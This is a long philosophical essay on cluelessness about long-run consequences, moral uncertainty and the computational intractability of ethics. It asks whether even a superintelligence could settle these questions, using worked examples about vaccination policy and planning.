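# Can moral right and wrong be decided in the long term, even by a superintelligence?

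## What it would mean to decide right and wrong in the long term

Ethics is the study of which acts are right, what is good, and why. Nearly every moral theory gives some weight to an act's consequences, which do not stop after a year or a century. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether anyone can work out what is right once all the later consequences count. Some think nobody can, and a few of them add that even a superintelligence, a reasoner (real or imagined) that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, would do no better. Others think that ethics is a young subject and that a better reasoner would find answers people have missed.

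People on the two sides are often arguing about different questions: which act has the best results over all time, which moral principles are correct, and whether these questions have answers at all. Someone can be hopeful about one of them and give up on the others. Suppose a government pays for a vaccination programme that will save 1,000 children. Nobody knows what the children's descendants will do, so nobody knows whether the programme makes history go better overall. Even if somebody did know, people would still disagree about whether adding people to the world is good, and there may be no fact that settles that disagreement.

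### Results over all time

Whether paying for the vaccines leads to a better history than refusing is mostly a question about what will happen. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves discusses a very similar case, a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The standard calculation counts the years of life a rescued child gains, say 60, but leaves out the children that child will later have and the effect of lower child mortality on how many children other parents have. Together, these effects on population size may well be far larger than the benefit to the child, and there are reasonable arguments both that they are good and that they are bad.

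Empirical uncertainty is not knowing what will happen. Most of it is ordinary, and people cope with it. Cluelessness is the troubling kind, in which a person has no adequate basis for saying which of two acts has better consequences overall.

### Which principles are correct

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that knows every effect of a carbon tax, including that it would make people alive today poorer and people in the future better off on balance. Its members still don't know whether to pass the tax, because they don't know how to weigh future people against present ones. This is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral principles are correct, and more forecasting can't remove it.

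The vaccination programme is harder to judge because it changes how many people there will be. Take a region of 100,000 people, each with a welfare score of 50. Suppose that a century after the programme begins, the region has 103,000 people, but crowding has lowered the average score to 49. Three people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about the programme. Someone who wants the largest total welfare should favour it, because the total is 5,047,000 instead of 5,000,000, while someone who wants the highest average should oppose it. Someone who thinks that a person who never exists loses nothing will ignore the extra 3,000 lives and weigh the benefit to the rescued children against the loss to their neighbours.

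Each of these rules also has awkward implications in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry describes a government that could prevent overcrowding by providing free contraceptives. Maximising total welfare seems to require withholding them, even though each person would then be worse off. Counting only suffering would mean providing them, but it also seems to favour painlessly killing everyone, since the dead feel no pain.

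The disagreement so far is among consequentialists, who think that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Others reject that premise, and the usual test case is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five. Defenders of duty-based (deontological) theories say the surgeon must not do it, even if five survivors are a better result than one. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Crisp (2011), in *Ethics*, describes their revival of Aristotle in the later twentieth century as a reaction against the excesses of both consequentialism and deontology.

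The government still has to forecast consequences if it appeals to duty or virtue, for example by reasoning that it should pay because it has a duty to protect its children. As Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory will treat good and bad consequences as at least relevant. Uncertainty is a problem for duties too. Driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and nobody thinks this makes the trip wrong, so a believer in a strict duty not to kill must say how much risk is too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* entry considers a limit of 0.1% and asks what could justify that figure over 0.2% or 0.01%.

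A machine could apply any of these theories without settling which is correct. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that a system which treats every moral question as one about maximising utility is not yet making moral judgements, because a moral judge must be able to wonder whether maximising utility is right. That seems correct for the vaccination case. The machine would report that the programme raises the total, which the person who cares about the average already accepts.

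### Whether there is an answer to find

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) entry sets a lower bar, on which moral claims have only to aim at reporting facts and sometimes succeed.) Anti-realists deny it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry sorts them into three groups:

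- Noncognitivists think moral judgements do not aim at truth. In A. J. Ayer's version, "stealing money is wrong" does the same job as saying "stealing money!" in a disapproving tone.
- Error theorists think moral judgements do aim at truth and always miss, which is roughly what an atheist thinks about claims that God loves us.
- Non-objectivists think there are moral facts, but that these depend on us, as the price of a diamond does.

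Two forms of anti-realism, noncognitivism and error theory, imply that nobody can know what is right. Non-objectivism, a third form, allows moral knowledge, just as a jeweller can know that a diamond is worth $1,000 even though its value depends on what people will pay. Realism doesn't guarantee moral knowledge. If moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, then everyone could be wrong about them, including a superintelligence.

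Some views are hard to place under either heading. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues that "right" names a fixed question, or a fixed framework, that comes from a particular starting point. Argument can change what people value, and even what they count as a moral argument, but all these changes begin from that starting point. A mind with a different starting point would presumably be asking a different question.

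Some moral questions may also have no answer, even if others do. A person might think it true that torture is wrong, but think there is no fact about whether 103,000 people at 49 are better than 100,000 people at 50. Philosophers call this moral indeterminacy. It differs from ignorance, because an ignorant person has something left to learn. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and disagreement alone is poor evidence of indeterminacy. People disagree even in fields where nobody doubts that there are facts, and some realists trace most moral disputes to disputes about non-moral matters. For example, two ministers who disagree about the vaccines may actually disagree about next century's food supply.

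The same doubt can apply to the forecast. If nature contains real chance, there may be no single history that refusing the vaccines would have produced. Greaves assumes determinism, under which each act would lead to one definite future. She thinks dropping this assumption would complicate her argument without changing anything important in it.

### Best in fact and right on the evidence

The word "ought" has two senses, and when someone lacks information, the same act can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. In a standard example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

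Given all the facts, the best thing for Jill to do is to prescribe the cure, whichever it is. That is what she objectively ought to do. Given the evidence she has, she should prescribe A, and that is what she subjectively ought to do. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this evidence-based sense "prospective" and keeps "subjective" for what follows from a person's beliefs, which matters if she has misread her evidence.)

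The usual way to choose based on evidence is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

- Drug A: 1 × 90 = 90
- Drug B or C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

So Jill should choose A, even though it is the one drug she knows is not objectively best. This means "do whatever is most likely to be objectively right" is bad advice. The sum combines probabilities, which come from evidence about the world, with scores, which come from a view about what matters. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about the scores.

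Suppose a great-grandchild of one of the vaccinated children starts a war that kills millions. If only results count, and nothing equally good makes up for the war, the government objectively ought not to have paid. But it had no evidence that the war would happen, so it may well have done what it subjectively ought to do. Pessimists about the long run have a fairly easy case about the objective ought. It is harder to settle whether their doubts also apply to the subjective ought, because calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and evidence about distant effects may not supply good enough ones.

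### Four senses of "decide"

Even with all this in place, "can anyone decide?" could mean at least four things.

Deciding right and wrong in the long term could mean knowing the answer, which requires a true belief held on good grounds. An official who correctly guesses that the vaccines will turn out for the best does not know that they will.

It could mean computing the answer in time to act on it, since a verdict on the programme is not much use after the children have died. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve moral problems. He finds that most of the ones he examines are intractable, meaning that the resources they need grow out of reach as the problem grows. Suppose a government is choosing among 100 yes-or-no measures that all affect one another, so that it has to assess every possible package. There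 are 2^100 packages, and a machine that assessed a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Proving the answer to others is even harder in some ways. If a machine presented a package of measures, experts might confirm that it is a good one, but to confirm that it is the best, they may have to compare it with all the alternatives, which is the job they wanted the machine to do. A moral proof also needs premises that its audience accepts, so a proof that assumes we should maximize total welfare would not work for someone who cares about average welfare instead. People could take the machine's word for it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism notes that we seem unwilling to defer to experts about morality.

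Lastly, "decide" could mean acting defensibly without knowing the answer. The government must either fund the programme or not, and waiting means not funding it. MacAskill and his co-authors focus on this sense of deciding, and call an option "appropriate" when a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer no other. Consequentialists take a similar approach when critics complain that their theory requires people to calculate every consequence for everyone, forever. Most reply that the theory is a criterion of what makes acts right, not a procedure for choosing, just as physics governs the flight of a golf ball but golfers don't solve equations before they swing. People can therefore aim at the best results by following rules of thumb. This reply doesn't show that anyone can tell which rules of thumb work well over a thousand years.

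### What more intelligence could change

A task is impossible in practice if it would take more time, memory or data than anyone can get, and impossible in principle if no amount would be enough. The 2^100 packages are an obstacle in practice, even though no machine of that speed will ever finish going through them. The standard example of an obstacle in principle is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. Problems like this are called undecidable. If a moral question had no fact to settle it, that would also be an obstacle in principle, simply because there would be nothing to find.

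Extra intelligence can only help with practical obstacles, and how much it helps depends on what the superintelligence has. People usually assume it has speed, memory and better inference. It could run through far more scenarios before the ministers vote, consider every population study at once, and learn more from the same data than any demographer could. But it could not measure the state of every brain and every cloud, and its computation would be limited. With perfect measurement and unlimited computation, it would know nearly all the facts, and the forecast would stop being a problem. The choice between the total and the average would still be open, as it was for the government with the carbon tax.

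Philosophers and computer scientists have defended six positions on all this, some of which are compatible with one another:

1. The consequences of an act run so far ahead that nobody has an adequate basis for judging which of two acts is better overall, and a superintelligence would not have one either.
2. Moral problems are too hard to compute, so that even a reasoner with the right principles and good data often could not find the best act in any realistic amount of time.
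3. Some moral questions have no consistent answer, or have an answer that no reasoner could know.
4. Moral answers depend on who reflects and how, so two people could each reason with full information and without errors (idealised reflection) and still end up in different places.
5. There are moral truths, and a better reasoner would find many that people have missed.
6. Acting rightly does not need the final answer, because people can act well on the evidence and principles they already have.

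## The view that consequences run too far ahead to be judged

G. E. Moore gave an early and very strict version of this position in the chapter "Ethics in Relation to Conduct" of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that a person's duty is whichever possible act would produce the most good in total. To show that an act is a duty, someone would have to know everything it will affect "throughout an infinite future", how good or bad each effect is, and how all the effects combine. They would also have to know this for every alternative. Nobody knows nearly enough about causes and effects to do this, so Moore concluded that ethics cannot give anyone a list of duties.

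Moore argued that a person's options include acts they never consider, since people sometimes say that a man failed in his duty because he didn't think of something he could have done. A government that compares paying for vaccines with refusing has therefore looked at only two of an enormous number of options. It might learn that paying is the better of the two, but not that paying is its duty.

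Moore thought that finding the best of a few likely options would be enough for practical purposes, but even this requires a large assumption. No sensible person relies on a forecast that goes beyond a few centuries, so anyone who calls the vaccines probably better is assuming that later events won't reverse the result. Moore thought that without a proof of this assumption, nobody has any rational ground for calling one option even probably right and the other wrong. His rough idea for a possible proof was that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same either way, so an act's effects spread out until they hardly matter. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart later compared these fading effects to ripples on a pond.

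### Small acts and who gets born

Greaves argues that the effects of an act do not fade like ripples. Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere at slightly different times than they would have, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different children. The number of people who owe their existence to the act grows with each generation. Moore wrote when people knew little about genetics and may not have seen this.

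James Lenman made the best-known modern argument for cluelessness about consequences in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller quotes his main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy led to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims.

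Richard did not need to be especially unlucky for this to happen. Hitler's family tree has on the order of 2^100 places for ancestors in Angie's time, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Shiller points out that most people of that era who had any descendants in the 20th century were ancestors of Hitler.

A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, sets out the full argument in nine steps, which go roughly as follows:

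1. Acts that affect who is born have vast effects that nobody can trace, and so do acts that lead to such acts.
2. Many of the most serious acts affect who is born, and a very large number of trivial ones lead to acts that do.
3. So the effects that people can foresee are a drop in the ocean of the effects these acts actually have.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
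5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether a serious act is right.
6. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler drastically changed who was born afterwards.
7. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
8. But people can easily tell that he did.
9. So consequentialism is false.

Lenman argues against consequentialism, not against the possibility of moral knowledge. His argument fails unless people know that Hitler acted wrongly. Someone who is certain that only results count could reverse the argument and conclude that nobody knows whether the Holocaust was wrong, but few people would accept that. A consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by saying that an act is right or wrong because of the results the agent could expect, and according to the handout, there may be independent reasons for saying so. Lenman prefers theories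 that focus on character and the will, although these may also have trouble with distant effects if they include a duty not to cause harm.

The handout also considers counting fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech, other people's free choices often break a causal chain, so Hitler's crimes would not be consequences of anything Richard did. But this doesn't fit well with caring about results, because the reasons for sending famine relief seem the same whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

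### Chance

Lenman's story also assumes that history would have gone very differently without Hitler. Tolstoy thought that "great men" such as Napoleon had no impact. Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, finds this view implausible for Hitler, Lenin and Mao, and notes that the argument requires only that a very small number of people matter.

Shiller has a better way to defend Moore's idea that effects fade. If nature contains real chance, sparing Angie left open a huge number of possible futures, and as a group they might have looked much like the futures in which Richard killed her. Shiller compares this to putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle, which doesn't change the odds of drawing any card afterwards. Chance may have had the same effect over the generations between Angie and Hitler. Hitler could not have existed without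 Angie, but somebody much like him might have been about as likely if Richard had killed her.

This only works if chance events are very common, and Shiller says it is unclear whether there are any. It also requires the futures that an act leaves open to resemble a random sample of all those that were open before. That is plausible for a bandit's whim but less so for a vaccination programme, which pushes population size in one direction. Even a small push can matter. If a future catastrophe would kill a million people, raising its probability by one in a thousand adds 1,000 expected deaths, as many as the programme prevents.

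Chance also makes it doubtful that there is an answer to know. If a government pays for the vaccines, the results of refusing are only hypothetical. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is no truth about how such hypothetical chance events would have turned out, just as it isn't true that a coin nobody tossed would have landed heads. He thinks determinism doesn't solve the problem, because the government could refuse in many slightly different ways. The minister might sign the refusal a moment earlier or later, and that could change who is born for the rest of history. If Hájek is right, even a superintelligence could not find out which choice would have had the best results.

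Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a coin toss. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did it, since the coin might land the other way, but doing it would obviously be wrong. To explain why, a moral theory has to be based on what might happen and how likely it is, not only on what *would* happen.

### Effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves's reply to Lenman also relies on probabilities. She agrees that nobody can know which of two acts will actually have better results, and she rejects the hope that the good and bad effects will cancel out over time. Suppose each later effect of the vaccination programme adds or removes one life, with equal probability and independently of the others. Some of these effects will offset each other, but the typical surplus on one side grows with the square root of their number. After about 1.6 million effects,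 the average surplus is larger than the 1,000 children saved. After 100 million effects, there is about a 46% chance that the later effects add up to a net loss of more than 1,000 lives. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act has better consequences than another.

The options' expected values can still be compared, because for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If the dictator would kill ten million people and has a one in a billion chance of arising either way, each option loses 0.01 lives in expectation, and the difference between them stays the same. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. If all the distant effects of the vaccines were like this, the expected advantage of paying for them would still be 1,000 lives.

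Lenman objects that this depends on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probability when their evidence doesn't favour any of them. A well-known problem with the principle is that its results depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The probability that the cover is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some restricted version must be true, even though nobody has worked out exactly what it is. Her reason is that statisticians who analyse medical trials typically start from probabilities that favour no hypothesis. Someone who rejected all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

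The philosopher Richard Chappell doesn't think the reply needs any such principle. In an essay that shares its title with Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, he argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and that our ignorance of the long term gives no reason to change that figure. He thinks the sceptic has to show that some other figure is better.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks Greaves requires too much symmetry. Helping the old lady makes it more likely that in five years you will have befriended her or fallen in love with her son, so the distant effects of the two options are not equally probable. Friederich requires only that there be no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better than those of the other. This weaker condition fits real cases better, but it doesn't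 guarantee that the distant effects add exactly zero.

Lenman also objects that the reason we can see seems too small to matter next to everything we don't know. He imagines Allied commanders on D-Day choosing between two beaches, A and B. One is probably much better for winning the war, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog's injury gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B.

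Cowen explains this intuition with his Principle of Roughness. Someone who thinks Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal doesn't have to rank Beethoven higher after the discovery of a lovely two-minute piano piece of his, but fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth would justify doing so. Similarly, if landing at beach A would kill 100 civilians instead of hurting a dog, the commanders should clearly choose beach B, even though they don't know which landing would win the war. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. These replies work well against Lenman's example, where the unknown effects are the same on both sides.

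### Complex cluelessness and a range of probabilities

Greaves thinks some cases are harder. In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be systematically better than those of another and other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is the effect of saving children on population size. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide fewer of their own and citizens may stop demanding them.

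The principle of indifference doesn't help here. An argument that the world is overpopulated and an argument that it is underpopulated aren't symmetrical, because they rely on different evidence. Neither is conclusive, but that doesn't make each 50% likely to be right.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this situation should have imprecise probabilities, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The range contains every probability that the evidence does not rule out. To see what difference this makes, suppose the vaccination programme certainly saves 1,000 lives and also has a long-run effect of either plus or minus 1,000,000 lives. Let *p* be the probability that the long-run effect is good. The expected value of paying for the programme is

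1,000 + 1,000,000*p* − 1,000,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(2*p* − 1).

| Probability that the long-run effect is good | Expected value in lives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.49 | −19,000 |
| 0.4995 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 0.51 | 21,000 |

If *p* is exactly 0.5, the expected long-run effect is zero and the government should fund the programme. But if the evidence only shows that *p* is between 0.49 and 0.51, the expected value is between −19,000 and 21,000. The government then can't tell whether the programme does good or harm in expectation, even though the range for *p* is only two percentage points wide.

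Doubling the number of children saved barely helps if the long-run effect stays the same size. The range of expected values becomes −18,000 to 22,000, which still includes zero. A programme that did the opposite, killing 1,000 children and reversing the long-run effect, would have an expected value between −21,000 and 19,000. That range also includes zero, so the calculation doesn't show that the programme is wrong. Many people will take this as a sign of a mistake, perhaps in the choice of range or in the idea that only expected results matter.

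When the range includes zero, what a person should do depends on a further rule. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. He argues that this rule, combined with deep uncertainty about indirect effects, undermines the usual case for ranking some charities above others.

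One way to avoid the problem is to insist that a rational person always has a single probability, however they arrive at it. Greaves admits that this view may be correct. It would always produce an answer, but a small difference in probability could reverse that answer. Two officials might read the same population studies and settle on probabilities of 0.5 and 0.499. The first would calculate a gain of 1,000 lives and the second a loss of 1,000, and neither could show that the other had misread the evidence.

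### How much a better reasoner would have to learn

To give the government an answer, a superintelligence would only have to show whether *p* is above or below 0.4995. It would not need to know the whole future. If its range stayed centred on 0.5, it would have to cut the width from 0.02 to less than 0.001. It could also find evidence that moves the range without narrowing it. A range from 0.50 to 0.52 is as wide as the original, but every value in it favours paying.

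Getting that evidence could be very hard. If the superintelligence had only the record of similar programmes, it would need the long-run results of about four million of them to estimate a probability near 0.5 to within 0.0005 with 95% confidence. A good theory of how populations and institutions develop could replace much of this data, but someone would have to test the theory, and the results it predicts take centuries to arrive. Chaos would add to the difficulty, because small measurement errors can grow quickly. Larger stakes would also demand more precision. If the long-run effect were plus or minus a billion lives, the break-even probability would be 0.4999995, and a range centred on 0.5 would have to be a thousand times narrower to exclude it.

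So whether a superintelligence would be clueless too depends on how much evidence the world contains, and the answer could differ from act to act. Better reasoning might reveal a mistake in one of the arguments about population, which might move *p* well away from 0.5. But more considerations could also widen the range.

The calculation also understates the difficulty by assuming that the possible outcomes are already known. An official considering smallpox vaccination in 1800 could not have listed nuclear war among the things a larger population might affect. Philosophers call this unawareness. It goes beyond being unsure how likely an outcome is, because nobody can assign a probability or a value to an outcome they have never thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of essays that unawareness leaves people who want to do the most good for everyone, over all time, without a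 sound basis for preferring one strategy to another.

An obvious response is to add "something else" to the list of outcomes. Its probability is fairly easy to estimate, since history is full of surprises. Its value is harder to estimate, particularly whether it would be better or worse if the government paid. Someone who has no idea could treat the two options as symmetrical, as Greaves does for the dictator. But that symmetry came from comparing one story with its exact counterpart, and here there are no stories to compare. A superintelligence would think of many outcomes that people have missed, but it couldn't check that its own list was complete.

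Cowen replies that even this kind of ignorance comes in degrees. Someone may have "no idea" what their birthday surprise will be and "no idea" whether there is intelligent life on other planets, but they know a good deal more about the birthday. That seems right, and it means unawareness does not make every distant question equally hard to answer. But his point doesn't show that the little anyone knows is enough to place *p* above 0.4995.

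### Whether large benefits escape the problem

Cowen thinks the problem mostly affects small benefits. He asks what to do about a suicide bomber about to set off a nuclear weapon in Manhattan. Stopping him will change who is born, and one of those people might be another Hitler. Everyone should still want to stop the bomber, because the explosion would kill millions and could lead to more attacks or a wider collapse, and there is no comparable reason to expect good to come of it. From examples like this, Cowen arrives at what he calls "big event consequentialism", the view that people should give more weight to preventing great disasters and less to things like a dog's broken leg.

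The bomber example suits Cowen's argument because the immediate effects and the likely long-term ones point the same way, which may not be true of the vaccines. In the worked example, a programme that saved more than 20,000 children would have a positive expected value across the whole range, as long as the long-run effect stayed at 1,000,000. But if that effect comes from population growth, it should increase with the number of children saved. Saving 20,000 children would then put 20,000,000 lives at stake in the long run, and the expected value would lie between −380,000 and 420,000, so the government would be just as clueless as it was with the smaller programme.

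Cowen also points out that an asteroid might destroy the earth before the distant effects arrive, in which case only the immediate benefit would count. If everything else is impossible to estimate, he says, this possibility should decide the matter. A 1% chance of such an asteroid would move the bottom of the government's range from −19,000 to −18,800, so the government still couldn't tell whether paying is better. Cowen's argument works if the other 99% is neutral between the options. But in complex cluelessness there are reasons on both sides, and a small chance of a short future doesn't remove them.

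Cowen's strongest point is about information. The beach example depends on the commanders knowing nothing about which beach is better. If they learn that beach A would be better in a windstorm, and otherwise have no idea, they should choose beach A even though windstorms are rare at that time of year. People usually know a little about the major effects of what they do, but Cowen doesn't think this justifies much confidence. He compares choosing a policy to betting on a roulette wheel that lands on the number two slightly more often than it should, where two is the best bet but still loses most of the time.

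Chappell gives a different reply, that even complete cluelessness about consequences wouldn't show that they don't matter, because something can matter even if nobody can keep track of it. Jill, the doctor in Jackson's example, can't tell which drug would cure her patient and which would kill him, but it would be strange to conclude that it doesn't matter whether he lives. Likewise, even if nobody can foresee how the vaccines will affect people in a thousand years, those people still matter, and a theory that counts them could still be true.

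This is a good answer to Lenman, who wants to show that consequentialism is false, but not to someone who says only that nobody can know what is best, since the doctor doesn't know either. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, defends consequentialism in a similar way, arguing that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real external world. The comparison fits the imaginary dictators well but population growth less well, because nobody has evidence that an evil demon is deceiving them, whereas demographers have plenty of evidence that child mortality affects birth rates.

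### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich tries to separate the distant effects that people should worry about from those they can ignore. A cause is insensitive if it would have the same effect under many different conditions. Flicking a switch, for example, turns on a lamp whatever the weather or people's moods. A cause is sensitive if a small change in conditions would have prevented the effect. Helping an old lady might lead to the conception of a child named Max, but only because thousands of other people did exactly what they did that day. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to single out the person who helped her as the cause of Max's existence, and he thinks people are not responsible for effects like this.

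He acknowledges that the distinction doesn't line up perfectly with the one between simple and complex cluelessness. A traveller at a fork in the road may have no idea which way leads to the harbour, even though whether she catches her boat depends very reliably on her choice. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, goes further and argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

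Friederich applies his distinction to Greaves's bed-net charity and considers three kinds of bad effect:

- Saving lives in poor countries might always backfire, because larger populations use up resources and cause ecological collapse. Writers such as Paul Ehrlich held dark views of this kind in the 1960s. Since then, life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and the disasters on the scale they predicted haven't happened.
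- The nets might do harm in the particular places that receive them. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked at whether they make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, create unfairness within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It found that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.
- One particular net might save a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader. This would depend on a long series of coincidences, so Friederich sets it aside.

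This approach is useful because it turns a vague worry about the future into questions that researchers can study. A better reasoner could also look for many more of these systematic effects than GiveWell can. But the evidence covers only decades. It makes the most familiar story about overpopulation less likely, but leaves open what a larger population will do to the world over the next thousand years. Friederich makes a good case that donors needn't be paralysed, though he hasn't shown that anyone knows whether the total effect is good or bad.

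Friederich is more pessimistic about projects that aim at the distant future from the start. Greaves has suggested such projects, for example reducing the risk of human extinction, as a response to complex cluelessness. He doubts that a medieval peasant could have done anything to systematically improve the prospects of people living today. People now may be in a better position, if the risks to humanity's survival are unusually high and there are reliable ways to reduce them. But these methods tend to have several effects that work against each other. Cutting stockpiles of nuclear weapons could make a first strike more tempting. Developing advanced AI to stay ahead of less careful competitors could produce it before anyone knows how to make it safe.

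Friederich's most detailed example is research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. The research could help governments limit global warming, but it could also persuade them that cutting emissions is less urgent, which might leave the world hotter. Researchers could study the bed nets using the charity's past work, but geoengineering has no similar record. Even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions, and so cause the harm that researchers wanted to measure.

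## The view that moral problems are too hard to compute

A government that could foresee the results of every policy would still have to find the best one, and there may be too many to check. Stenseke separates this problem from forecasting by imagining an oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any act or plan would be. Even with the oracle, finding the best plan can take impossibly long. From this and other results, he concludes that perfect moral machines, which would always do exactly what their moral theory prescribes, are impossible.

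### From salads to policies

Stenseke introduces the idea with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of its ingredients' tastes, a customer could walk along the bar once and take everything with a positive score. That would take 30 decisions, and a bar with 1,000 ingredients would take 1,000. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple might each score above 9 out of 10 and be disgusting together. If any combination can taste better or worse than the sum of its parts, the only way to be sure of finding the best salad is to consider every combination. Each ingredient is either in or out, so there are 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 possible salads. At one a second, imagining them all would take 34 years.

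Every extra ingredient doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more ingredients. At a billion salads a second, checking every combination takes about a second for 30 ingredients, 13 days for 50 and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, but that is the time at one salad a second.)

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The salad problem is intractable because 2^*n* eventually outgrows every such power, but it is still decidable, because a customer with enough time would reach the end of the list.

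Policies can interact as ingredients do. A new road makes a clinic more useful, while two vaccination campaigns may compete for the same nurses. A government that can adopt only one measure needs to consult the oracle only once for each, but a government that can adopt any number faces the salad problem. The number of plans grows even faster if order matters, as it does when training nurses before opening a clinic works better than training them afterwards.

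| Available measures | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

A machine that checks a billion plans a second could go through every plan for 20 measures in about a thousandth of a second if the order of the measures didn't matter. If the order did matter, it would need about 210 years. A machine a million times faster could handle only four more measures in those 210 years.

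This argument is a proof, but it assumes that the oracle's answers follow no pattern, so that any plan the government hasn't asked about could be the best. Real policies usually have a pattern. Suppose there are 100 measures in a row and the value of each depends only on whether the government adopts the one before it. A planner can then work along the row and keep two plans at each step, the best one that includes the latest measure and the best one that leaves it out. This takes about 400 sums instead of 2^100 consultations, and it always finds the best plan.

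Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, make a similar point about planning in general. In the worst case, the number of plans to compare grows exponentially with how far ahead the planner looks, but the growth can stay polynomial if each person or group directly affects only a few others. Long-run policies may be among the hardest cases, because something like population growth affects food, schools and the climate at once.

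### Consequences, duties and character

Most of Stenseke's other results are existing computer science theorems that he applies to ethics. He also assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems, checking a proposed solution is quick but finding one is not. Nearly all computer scientists accept this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem quickly.

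The problem gets harder for consequentialists when they lose the oracle and have to work out probabilities themselves. One standard tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, where a public holiday affects how many operators are at the station, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and so on up to who gets hit. His network has only eight variables and is easy to handle. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too.

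Planning is harder still when the world changes while the planner is looking elsewhere. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. The babysitters learn what a child is doing only by watching that child, and meanwhile the others may be getting into mischief. A health ministry with a few inspectors and hundreds of districts has much the same problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the general version is intractable. Even finding out whether the best schedule achieves anything is intractable, so no fast method can guarantee a good approximation in every case.

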